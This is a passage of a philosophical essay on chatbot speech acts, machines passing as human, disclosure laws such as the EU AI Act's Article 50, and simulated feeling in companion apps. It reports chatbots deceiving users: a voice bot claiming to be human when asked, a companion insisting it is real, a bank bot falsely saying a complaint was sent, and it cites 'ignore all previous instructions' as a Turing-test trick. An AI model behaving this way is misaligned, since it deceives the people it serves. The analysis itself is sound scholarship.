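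Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that the users are the ones pretending, by treating the chatbot as a fictional speaker. According to the leading theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker intends to communicate, follows social conventions or has the right causal links to the world. Mallory argues that chatbots satisfy none of these theories, so their output is literally meaningless. Yet people learn from it, and most of them are not deluded. Mallory thinks the best explanation is that they are playing a game of make-believe that is useful for finding things out. Similarly, someone can learn where Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, without believing that Italy is a boot.

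Mallory applies this view to the story of Weizenbaum's secretary. If the secretary had believed that ELIZA's therapist was an intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in the game, as people are when they cry at a play, and didn't want a colleague watching.

This account is kinder to the secretary than Weizenbaum was, and more plausible. But Mallory accepts that some people are mistaken, such as someone who argues with a bot on social media without knowing it is one. Williams and Bayne object that, on this theory, an advanced chatbot is no closer to being a speaker than a pocket calculator is. The theory also has trouble explaining the tourist, who doesn't seem to be pretending. A fictionalist can reply that the pretence needn't be conscious, since people use Orion's belt to find their way around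 the sky without thinking about the hunter. But if someone acts on a sentence, repeats it to friends and never thinks of it as a game, it is hard to see how this differs from believing it.

Another account applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to chatbots. Frankfurt used it for statements made with indifference to whether they are true, unlike lies, which require the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. The argument is that a chatbot with no intentions can't be trying to tell the truth, and if it does have intentions, it is trying to sound right. *The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the problem to training on human approval, which rewards a confident answer even when the model has nothing to base it on. Its example is a chatbot that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar.

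The word "indifferent" fits that chatbot well but others badly, because it can mean either not caring about the truth or producing answers that don't depend on it. A system can be indifferent in only the first sense, as a good thermometer is. Williams and Bayne describe experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. If a chatbot looks up the museum's website before it answers, its answers depend on the truth even more directly.

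Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhat like toddlers. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today meets only some of the requirements for assertion, or meets them only partly. The comparison seems fair, but the thermometer in their critics' example also meets two of the three conditions for sanctions, so it is hard to say why it isn't a proto-asserter too. A toddler also has parents who correct her and pay for what she breaks, whereas the tourist waiting in the rain still doesn't know whom to complain to about the chatbot.

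The philosopher Philip Nickel compares the company behind a chatbot to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She says the words, but the request is his, and he is responsible for it. On this view a chatbot doesn't need beliefs or interests, because it only conveys somebody else's speech act. This works well for a chatbot on a museum's own website, since the museum can reasonably be held to the opening hours the chatbot gives. It works badly when someone asks a general-purpose assistant for those hours, because the museum had no part in the answer, and nobody at the company that made the assistant chose the sentence or perhaps has any view about the museum.

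Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem with treating a chatbot as a company's spokesperson. Some spokespeople only read out a script, and a chatbot does more than that. Others choose how to put their employer's position, but they then make their own assertions about what the employer thinks. If a chatbot is like them, the doubts about whether a machine can assert anything apply again. This is a good reason not to say that the company literally asserts every sentence its chatbot produces, but a weaker reason to excuse the company, which can accept responsibility for sentences it didn't compose, as employers often do for their staff.

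### "I promise to remind you"

A promise is supposed to change what happens later, and it gives the other person a claim on whoever made it. If a friend promises to remind you about the dentist and forgets, you can reproach them, and they ought to make up for it. You can also release them from the promise beforehand.

Whether a chatbot's reminder will arrive depends on the software around the model. A bare language model does nothing between messages, so it can't start a conversation on Thursday morning, even if it said it would. If it can create an entry in a calendar app, the reminder will probably come. But being dependable isn't enough to make something a promise, since an alarm clock is just as dependable and promises nothing.

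None of the accounts that locate the speech act in the chatbot help much with promises. A promise made in a play binds only a character, and someone who needs a reminder about a dentist appointment can't rely on a make-believe promise. A proto-promise is also an odd idea. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, hold that nobody can promise or assert "to some degree". This is persuasive for promises, because you either have a claim on someone or you don't. Frankfurt's term "bullshit" doesn't quite fit either, since a promise isn't true or false, although a chatbot that offers reminders without any means of sending them comes close.

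The company can make a promise, however. If it sells a reminder service and lets its software accept bookings, customers have a claim against the company when a reminder fails to arrive. The safest design would probably drop the word "promise" and have the chatbot state what it has done, so that the user can check it. For example, the chatbot could say that it has added the appointment to the calendar for eight on Thursday.

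### "I'm sorry"

Chatbots often apologise, and Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) give several examples in *Chatbot apologies*. A user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and said it wanted to help make things right. The complaint was the first message in the chat, so the chat contained no evidence that the earlier answer existed. When another user asked Google's Gemini why it had made the surgeon in a story a man, it apologised for "a subconscious bias on my part".

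Apologies range from the rote, such as the recording a bank plays to callers on hold, to what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology, including accepting responsibility for the wrong, treating the victim as a moral agent, feeling regret and committing oneself not to do it again. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can never offer more than a rote apology, however well it fits the occasion. Many genuine human apologies also fall short of Smith's ideal, so Magnus and colleagues can't rely on his list alone and add arguments of their own.

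Unlike a statement of opening hours, an apology is about the speaker. To apologize, a chatbot would need beliefs about itself, and Magnus and colleagues hold that it can't get these by echoing people who say "I". If you hear someone say "I am angry", you don't conclude that you are angry. This is perhaps their weakest argument, since children also learn the word "I" from other people.

Their argument against make-believe is better. A tourist who pretends that a chatbot has told them something learns when a real museum opens, but a user who pretends that Copilot is sorry learns only about a pretend character. Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. The pretence would be useful if they apologised only when they were wrong, and more seriously for worse mistakes, because the user could then learn something about the mistake from the apology.

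The moral argument is the strongest. An apology repairs a relationship because the person who accepts it believes the other is accountable and able to commit to doing better. A chatbot that apologises to anyone who sounds annoyed has made no such commitment. Many chatbots now keep notes between conversations, so one might avoid repeating a mistake. Magnus and colleagues would still deny that this shows a change of heart. They are probably right, though a user who has just lost $130 may care more about whether the mistake happens again.

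Apologies do affect people. Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which people judged a robot that apologised to be more competent and likeable, although people with a more utilitarian attitude to the service responded better to compensation. A company therefore has a reason to make its chatbot apologise even if nothing else changes. Unlike the chatbot, the company could also investigate the mistake, fix it and pay compensation. An apology from the company would be better in that respect, but it would still be rote if the company did none of these things.

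### Whether the exchange is a real conversation

Denis (2026) argues in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* that talking with a chatbot is real conversation, not a simulation of it, even if chatbots can't promise or apologise and may not even assert. A computer can only simulate a storm, but it can actually multiply or play chess. Denis puts conversation in the second group because it consists of what the participants do. They address each other, respond to what came before, build up a shared subject and change its direction. All of this happens when a researcher disputes a chatbot's objection to a hypothesis and the chatbot revises the objection. A book can also change a reader's mind, but its text stays the same when the reader objects.

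Two familiar objections concern understanding. John Searle argued that a system can handle symbols correctly without knowing what they mean, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that learning the form of language from text is different from learning its meaning. Denis accepts that these objections limit what fluent replies can prove about the machine, but denies that they make the exchange unreal. A more serious objection draws on Robert Brandom's view that speaking means taking on commitments that others can hold you to. Denis grants that a chatbot doesn't do this as people do, and so distinguishes between each contribution shaping the next, which happens in a chatbot conversation, and the two sides holding each other responsible, which can't.

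Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, would say that this leaves out what matters most, which is respect. In ideal conversation, speakers respect each other by giving proper weight to what the other is trying to find out and acting accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint activity owes it in return, because taking it without returning it would be freeloading. We don't owe it to language models, so they can't be giving it to us, and therefore they aren't cooperative speakers. The ability to assert depends on the ability to cooperate in this way, so they can't assert either.

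A good example in favor of machine assertion comes from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker. Almotahari answers that passengers may learn the gate number either way, but only a person can give their word. The step about what we owe is doubtful. A chatbot that reliably adjusts its answers to what a user needs to know comes close to giving weight to the user's goal, and it isn't obvious that this alone would put the user in its debt.

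The linguist David Schlangen said in a keynote that exchanges with chatbots can feel very much like conversations, yet there is something weird about them. Schlangen (2025) calls chatbots "unreal speakers". Denis's comparison with chess suggests why. A player can move a bishop without meaning anything by it, but some of the moves in a conversation are promises and apologies, and a chatbot seems unable to make those. Denis is most convincing about the researcher, who can judge the chatbot's objection on its merits and, unlike the tourist, doesn't need its word for anything.

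### When nobody stands behind the words

Nickel allows that, in some cases, nobody may be responsible for artificial speech. The words can still be useful. Almotahari suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks, which people learn from without treating them as speakers who vouch for the time. But the tourist then needs some reason beyond a fluent answer to think that this chatbot is reliable about opening hours. The user also has to do all the checking, because no speaker shares the burden of being right. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, fears that generating text on a large scale will erode accountability more widely, as it becomes harder to tell who wrote something and what they meant.

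Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a rule for high-stakes questions, such as whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. A chatbot should answer with a flat yes or no only if it can produce a certificate showing what entitles it to that answer. Auditors must be able to check the certificate, and the public must be able to contest it. A citizen might, for example, accept a finding that payments bought a favourable lease but ask why corruption counts as serious only above $500,000. Without a certificate, the chatbot should answer "Undetermined", which means that it isn't entitled to a verdict, not that there is no truth of the matter. Jülich accepts that some questions will therefore get no verdict.

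This would be absurd for opening hours, where a link to the museum's website is enough. For Nadia, it would be enough if Sunny gave her a reference number when it said that it had sent her complaint. The bank's system would issue the number only when a complaint arrived, and she could quote it to an employee. The bank would then be vouching for that statement. Without the number, it may be true that nobody lied to her, because nobody asserted anything. But she would still have missed her deadline, and people can be deceived without anyone intending it.

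## Passing as human and the duty to say "I am a machine"

To deceive someone is, roughly, to cause them to believe something false. On the traditional view in philosophy, the deceiver must also intend the false belief, so a stranger who gives you wrong directions by mistake has not deceived you. On other accounts, deception requires no intent, only something that reliably produces false beliefs. For example, birds avoid a hoverfly because it has the stripes of a wasp, though the fly does not intend to mislead them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, apply this second approach to robots. They start from the person deceived and judge the deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, regardless of intent.

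Both approaches have trouble with chatbots. Under the first, a company whose chatbot fools thousands of people could escape the charge of deception because it never thought about the matter and the software may have no intentions. Under the second, the company may be deceiving even a customer who scrolled past a large notice, unless "reliably" excludes such cases. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* offers a definition between the two: a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some further end, whether the robot's or someone else's. If a designer adds breaths to a synthetic voice to keep callers on the line, that counts as deception, even if the designer never put the false belief into words. This definition seems the most useful of the three for chatbots, because an investigator can usually find out what a design feature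 is for without settling whether software has a mind.

Danaher then distinguishes three types of deception by what the false belief is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the machine. Sunny's report that it had sent Nadia's complaint is an example.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the machine lacks, such as worry about the user.
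- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity that the machine has. In an example that Danaher takes from earlier work, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Danaher considers the third type the worst, a form of betrayal. He argues that the second is usually not deception, a claim that matters most for apparent care and emotion. Passing as human involves both types. A chatbot that poses as a woman named Emma suggests a body and a life that it lacks. It also conceals that it can hold ten thousand such conversations at once and keep a transcript of each.

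### How well machines pass

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known modern version of Turing's game. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a research recruitment website, played 1,023 games that counted. An interrogator who can't tell the difference will pick the machine about half the time.

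| Machine | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When GPT-4.5 was given this persona, interrogators chose it over the real human in nearly three games out of four. Without the persona, it lost most of its games, although it was still told to convince the interrogator that it was human. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than a program from the 1960s. A model's ability to pass therefore depends heavily on its operator's instructions, which makes it hard for an operator whose chatbot regularly passes to claim that this is an accident.

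The interrogators were not very good at telling machines from humans. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in 19% they asked whether the other party was human. They did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did either. Mistakes and ignorance also helped a machine pass as human, and one interrogator chose a partner as human because it had made an error.

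Later tests in text point the same way. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in which the Finnish language and culture were expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that judges could do better than guess. People had done somewhat better in an earlier, much larger game by Jannai and colleagues (2023), in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that those facing a bot identified it 60% of the time.

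Speech has been harder to imitate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people in conversation with nine voice systems and asked 397 listeners to judge whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Listeners took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The machines were recognizable mostly by their delivery. Their replies made sense, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they seldom hesitated or said "um".

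These figures are probably a poor guide to real phone calls. The systems were all available by 2025, and voice software has been improving quickly. The listeners were also playing a game in which they knew some speakers were machines. Someone who answers the phone at work may have a bad line and a customer at the counter, and has no reason to suspect a machine.

### A call to a hair salon

On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played an audience of software developers a recording of Duplex, a voice system that books appointments for users, calling a hair salon. Duplex asked for a woman's haircut "for a client". When the employee asked for a moment to check, it answered "Mm-hmm", and the audience laughed and applauded. Nothing in the call suggests that the employee knew she was talking to software. Google's engineers said that Duplex used hesitations to sound natural and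 to cover delays.

The reaction outside the hall was much less friendly. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration horrifying, and others asked why a booking service needed to say "um" at all. Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product. In demonstrations that summer, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and told the person answering that it was recording the call.

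In 2019 the *New York Times* tried Duplex and found that people in a call centre had made several of the calls. Google said that humans started about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the machine started. Restaurant staff who had read about Duplex could therefore have mistaken a human caller for a machine.

Duplex is a good test case because little else was wrong with its call to the salon. Its request was truthful, since it was calling for someone who wanted a haircut. The salon stood to gain a customer, and the employee spent a minute on the call, as she would have with a human caller. If Duplex wronged her, it did so only by letting her think she was talking to a person.

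### Why people should be told

One argument is that the employee didn't agree to talk to a machine. People give each other patience, courtesy and some benefit of the doubt in conversation, and how much they give depends partly on whom they think they are talking to. The employee might have been happy to take bookings from a machine, but Google made that decision for her. However, callers don't owe each other every fact about themselves. A human assistant can book a haircut without mentioning that she is reading from a script. The consent argument therefore needs a reason why being a machine is a different sort of fact. The best reason is probably that a machine can't give its word or feel embarrassed, and the same software may be making thousands of identical calls.

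The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about the harm to everybody else than about the harm to the person deceived. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), he called machines that pass as human "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and compared them to forged banknotes. A forged note cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, but it also makes people doubt genuine notes. In the same way, each undetected machine gives people reason to doubt that a stranger who writes to them is a person. Dennett thought democracy could not survive this, because it depends on citizens who can inform and persuade each other. He wanted to ban both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with penalties as severe as those for counterfeiting money. He also wanted technical marks, like the pattern on banknotes that prevents some photocopiers from copying them.

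The comparison explains why a harmless call can still be part of a harmful practice. The salon employee loses nothing from one such call, but if half of all callers were machines, she would have reason to be curt with the human callers too. It is much less certain that the danger is as great as Dennett thought. People have long coped with spam, forged letters and anonymous accounts by relying more on people they know and channels they trust. That is a loss, especially for strangers with something worth saying, but it is far less serious than the end of democracy.

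There are also good reasons not to make the duty absolute. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a synthetic grandmother who keeps telephone fraudsters talking about her knitting so that they have less time for real victims. Announcing that she is a machine would defeat the purpose, and it is hard to see why O2 would owe fraudsters that disclosure. Police may have similar reasons for not disclosing that a suspect is talking to a machine. An absolute duty would also make Turing tests impossible, although their participants consent to being deceived.

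A strict rule could also hurt people. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may use a synthetic voice and choose among replies that a language model suggests. If a law treated the result as a machine's speech, that person would have to deny being the speaker. In 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that under California's bot bill, anyone falsely accused of being a bot might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human.

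These cases justify exceptions, but not for ordinary businesses. They also leave mostly intact a second, stricter duty not to deny being a machine when someone sincerely asks. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a 2024 test of a voice bot made by Bland AI. In a mock call from a skin clinic, testers easily got the bot to claim that it was human. A company that doesn't disclose its use of a bot may say that nobody asked, but it can't use that excuse once a patient has asked and received a false answer.

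### What disclosure costs

Companies have a financial reason not to disclose that a caller is a machine. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't say it was a machine, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its script was the same.

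The drop was smaller when disclosure came later in the call. Late disclosure helps the seller because customers hear most of the pitch before they learn they are talking to a machine. The drop was also smaller among customers with more experience of AI, so it would probably be smaller today.

The 80% figure doesn't by itself prove that customers have a right to know they are talking to a machine. A seller who hides a fact that buyers would act on is usually cheating them, but there are exceptions. Some customers would hang up on a worker because of his accent, and nobody thinks the company should announce his ethnicity at the start of the call. The case for disclosing software is stronger because the worker has privacy and equal treatment to lose, and software has neither. His accent also has no bearing on the loan, whereas a customer who relies on a salesperson's word has some interest in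 knowing whether a person is speaking.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), who had almost 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied about which. Bots got more cooperation from people than other people did, but only when the players believed the bot was human. Players who were correctly told that their partner was a bot didn't become more cooperative over time, even though the bot kept cooperating.

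Here the deception left the players better off, which counts against the view that disclosure always protects people. But the researchers had chosen a bot that rewards cooperation. A company can choose one that exploits it, and people who can't tell bots from humans can't be more careful with the exploitative kind. The experiment shows that disclosure can leave both sides worse off, but it gives weaker support for letting the party who profits from deception decide when to disclose.

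Disclosure also changes how comforting a message is. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) also found that people rated replies written by a language model as more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. A support line could therefore make callers feel better for a while by falsely telling them that they were talking to a human. They would presumably feel worse on finding out, and later callers would have less reason to believe that a human volunteer was human.

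Persuasion may be the exception. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels didn't significantly change how far the arguments moved people's opinions. These were single written messages, so the result may not apply to conversation. But it suggests that people use the label when deciding whom to buy from or confide in, and ignore it when judging an argument. Ignoring it may be reasonable, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it also means that labels offer little protection against bad arguments.

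### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect on 1 July 2019, was one of the first laws to address bots passing as human. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". It forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California if the user intends both to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

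The law adopts an intention account of deception and has the same weaknesses. A prosecutor has to prove what the user of the bot was trying to do. On the most natural reading, the law does not cover a bot that poses as a person but tells the truth about the product, or one that deceives lonely people for their company rather than their money or votes. Since it covers only online communication, it also would not have applied to Duplex's telephone call. AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed to extend the law to bots used for any purpose. Under the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, every bot would have to disclose what it is before an interaction and answer truthfully when asked.

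The EU's AI Act requires disclosure regardless of intentions. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn clearly, at the latest when the interaction starts, that they are interacting with an AI system. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

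Article 50 contains three other duties:

- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by biometric traits, must tell the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The same goes for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

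Of these duties, the duty to disclose emotion recognition relates most closely to Danaher's hidden states. A caller may know that a bank's voice system is a machine but not that it is measuring the anger in her voice.

How much the main duty demands depends on what counts as "obvious". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the exception for obvious cases is very narrow. It applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with a machine. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a character in a single-player video game. A chatbot on a company's help page doesn't, because customers might think a person is answering. The Commission adds that people can know such chatbots exist and still not recognise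 one.

Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a musical tone at the start of a call or a notice that "Services on this website use AI". Introducing Sunny as "your assistant" would not meet the bank's obligation either, because the word is too vague. A system must disclose that it is artificial whenever someone asks. An agent that makes bookings must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, so Duplex's original call would now fail both requirements. But if a human employee properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with a human and the duty doesn't apply. This exception protects the person with the synthetic voice. It may also tempt companies to have employees send AI drafts without properly reviewing them, and the Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review doesn't count.

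These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including to chatbots already on the market. Existing systems had a grace period, until 2 December, only for marking generated content. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

The European Commission says one prominent notice at the start is likely to be enough for most conversations, though it expects reminders in riskier settings such as companion apps. Some American laws also set disclosure rules specifically for companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes one such law in California.

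### What disclosure cannot do

If Nass and Moon were right about social habits, a notice can correct a belief without changing how people behave towards the chatbot. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite Marchegiani's argument that false ideas about a chatbot's human qualities can undermine people's autonomy even when they know it is a chatbot. People also soon stop reading a banner that they see on every website.

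The notice also leaves out whose purposes the chatbot's words serve, which may be what a user most needs to know. Danaher suggests asking this question, which is named after Cyrano de Bergerac, the hero of Edmond Rostand's play, who writes love letters for a handsomer man to send. Roxane falls in love with the letters but is wrong about whose feelings they express. Similarly, Nadia can know that Sunny is a machine without knowing that the bank has instructed it to offer expensive loans to people it has just refused, which matters far more to her decision about the loan.

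Fraudsters won't disclose anything either, and a rule that honest companies follow may even help them. Suppose a salon gets 1,000 calls, 500 of them from machines that nobody can tell from people. With no disclosure, any given caller is as likely to be a machine as a human. If 450 of the machines now announce themselves, only 50 of the remaining 550 callers, about 9%, are machines. The salon can trust callers who don't announce themselves as machines much more than before, which benefits the 500 humans. But the 50 machines that break the rule get the same extra trust, and they are the most likely to be fraudulent.

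Software that detects machines would help if it were reliable. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested language models on pairs of text dialogues, one between two humans and one between a human and an AI. The best model identified the human pair about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A real detector usually has to judge a single conversation without a second one for comparison, which is probably harder. With a similar error rate, it would regularly mislabel people as bots.

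Finally, knowing that you are talking to a machine is of limited use if there is nobody else to talk to. The argument from consent assumes that people can refuse to deal with a machine. Article 50 gives Nadia the information but no right to reach an employee. For that she has to rely on the separate rules about credit decisions. A new Californian law covers both disclosure and access to a person, as Faisal (2026) reports in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*. From 1 January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer service chatbot as human, on the telephone or online. A customer who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes, or a callback booked within one business day.

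## Simulated feeling when the user knows it is a machine

A companion app can obey every disclosure rule and still tell its users that it missed them. Suppose Owen, a retired widower, talks most evenings to a chatbot he has named Robin. He knows Robin is software and can explain roughly how it works. After nine days in hospital, he opens the app, reads "I missed you", and tears up.

The sentence is almost certainly false. Even if language models had feelings while they were running, Robin's model computed nothing for Owen during those nine days, so nothing was there to miss him. But the sentence deceives Owen only if he believes it, and he would say that he doesn't.

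The owners of the companion chatbot Replika probably don't believe it has feelings either. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that they market it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but say on a help page that "Replika is not a sentient being". Peters calls this strategic pretence, meaning that the company implies something for commercial reasons without treating it as true, and is ready to take it back.

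Danaher holds that simulated feeling is usually not deception, because behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of another's feelings. A robot that consistently acts as if it cared gives the same evidence as a person would. This argument doesn't fit Robin well, because people can also find out how a chatbot came to produce a sentence. If the developers instructed the model to greet every returning customer with "I missed you", the greeting isn't evidence that the model missed anyone.

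Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, agrees with Danaher that the word "deception" should be reserved for clear violations of social norms. An app that simulates love to sell a premium subscription or extract personal data is deceptive, even if the user knows it is a bot. A well-meant companion is deceptive only in a much weaker sense, which also covers any assistant that sounds sympathetic. On this view, whether Robin deceives Owen depends largely on why the company had it say that line.

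### False beliefs and autonomy

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani avoids the question of intent. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, was concerned with users who can't tell a chatbot from a person. A later article, *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs* (2025), locates the central problem in false beliefs about a chatbot's human qualities and their effect on autonomy, as Ferrario and colleagues summarise it. Spelled out, an argument of this kind needs three premises:

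1. Humanlike cues cause users to believe false things about a chatbot, such as that it is concerned about them.
2. Some of these beliefs affect what users choose to do, such as how much to confide or whose advice to follow.
3. People don't fully govern their own choices when they are badly mistaken about the facts behind them.

The cues therefore undermine autonomy, whether or not anybody meant to mislead. It is useful that the argument doesn't depend on intent, since intentions are hard to prove. Its first step is doubtful in Owen's case, because it isn't obvious that he believes anything false.

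Peters lists ten attitudes that somebody might have when they say that a chatbot is conscious. Three of them involve only the words. Besides strategic pretence, people may say it because it seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to a group such as a Replika fan forum. The others involve treating the claim as true to some extent in one's own thinking. For Owen they might look like this:

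- **Imagination.** He treats Robin's feelings as real while they chat, as he would a cartoon character's, and drops the idea afterwards.
- **Acceptance.** He doesn't judge that Robin has feelings, but he acts as if it might, for instance by telling it when he will be away.
- **In-between belief.** He sincerely says that Robin feels nothing, yet he feels guilty after snapping at it. It would be inaccurate to say either that he believes in its feelings or that he doesn't.
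- **Belief.** He thinks that Robin missed him. The belief is unbiased if he would give it up on seeing good evidence against it, and biased if he explains the evidence away because he wants the company.
- **Delusion.** Nothing can shake his conviction, and it is damaging his life. Peters separates delusions that are merely implausible, such as that a chatbot is in love with the user, from bizarre ones, such as that it is a god.

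In recent surveys that Peters cites, most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious. That answer could express any of the ten attitudes, so the surveys don't show how many people hold a false belief.

People who know how a chatbot works and are moved anyway seem most likely to be in a state of in-between belief. In *Missing the Human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) report on diaries they kept during about two weeks with Replika in September 2023. All three knew that a language model produces text without meaning it. One still began to feel sorry for the chatbot, because it was often confused and kept apologising, and eventually bought it some jeans.

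Pity of this sort is weak evidence of a false belief, though. Owen's behavior when the app is closed would be better evidence. If he leaves his sister's house early because he thinks Robin will be waiting, he is acting on a false belief, and Marchegiani's argument applies to him. The argument probably doesn't apply if he only sheds a few tears.

### Make-believe

Mallory's account of chatbots as fictional speakers can explain Owen's tears without assuming he was deceived. People have real emotions about characters they know are invented, and on this account Owen is moved by Robin in the same way.

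The philosopher Tom Roberts defends a view of this kind. According to Neuroscience News, he thinks that treating chatbots as loveable fictional characters explains why people confide in them but have few qualms about wiping their memories or switching them off. Users don't worry that a chatbot is bored or lonely when nobody is talking to it. The theory fits a lot of ordinary use, but it fits "I missed you" less well, because that line invites Owen to imagine that Robin was lonely without him.

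Even if the theory is right, it may not settle the ethical questions. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, argue that make-believe helps explain how people interact with chatbots but does not resolve the worries about dependency, exploitation and lost autonomy. People who know that poker is a game can still lose their houses playing it. Companion apps also differ from novels, which are finished before the reader opens them and whose authors can't use what the reader confesses. Robin's makers can change its character while people are using it if a clingier one keeps more customers paying.

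Magnus and colleagues consider whether companion apps might be a special case, in which users are content to pretend about a character and don't need to learn anything about the world. They reply that people who use AI are not typically just playing a game. Owen also asks Robin whether to take his new tablets with food, and he wants a true answer. Robin gives advice in the same window and the same voice it uses to play the character.

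Users who play along with a chatbot also need to be able to stop. In the study by Monti and colleagues, one researcher kept telling the chatbot that it was a bot. It replied, "I can assure you, I am real", and at another point blamed the researcher for mistaking it for a person. This was the free version of one app in 2023, and others may behave better. But a chatbot that keeps claiming to be real when the user is trying to stop pretending is no longer offering make-believe. Ferrario and colleagues report Mark Coeckelbergh's claim that an illusion is not necessarily a problem when people knowingly take part in it. To meet that condition, Robin would have to stop pretending whenever Owen sincerely asked whether it had missed him.

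### Self-deception

Kaczmarek's main concern is instead that users may deceive themselves. Self-deception here means that what people want distorts what they believe. Her example is a man who has chatted for days with an AI girlfriend. He knows it is a bot, but he lets its declarations of love make him feel less lonely and more attractive.

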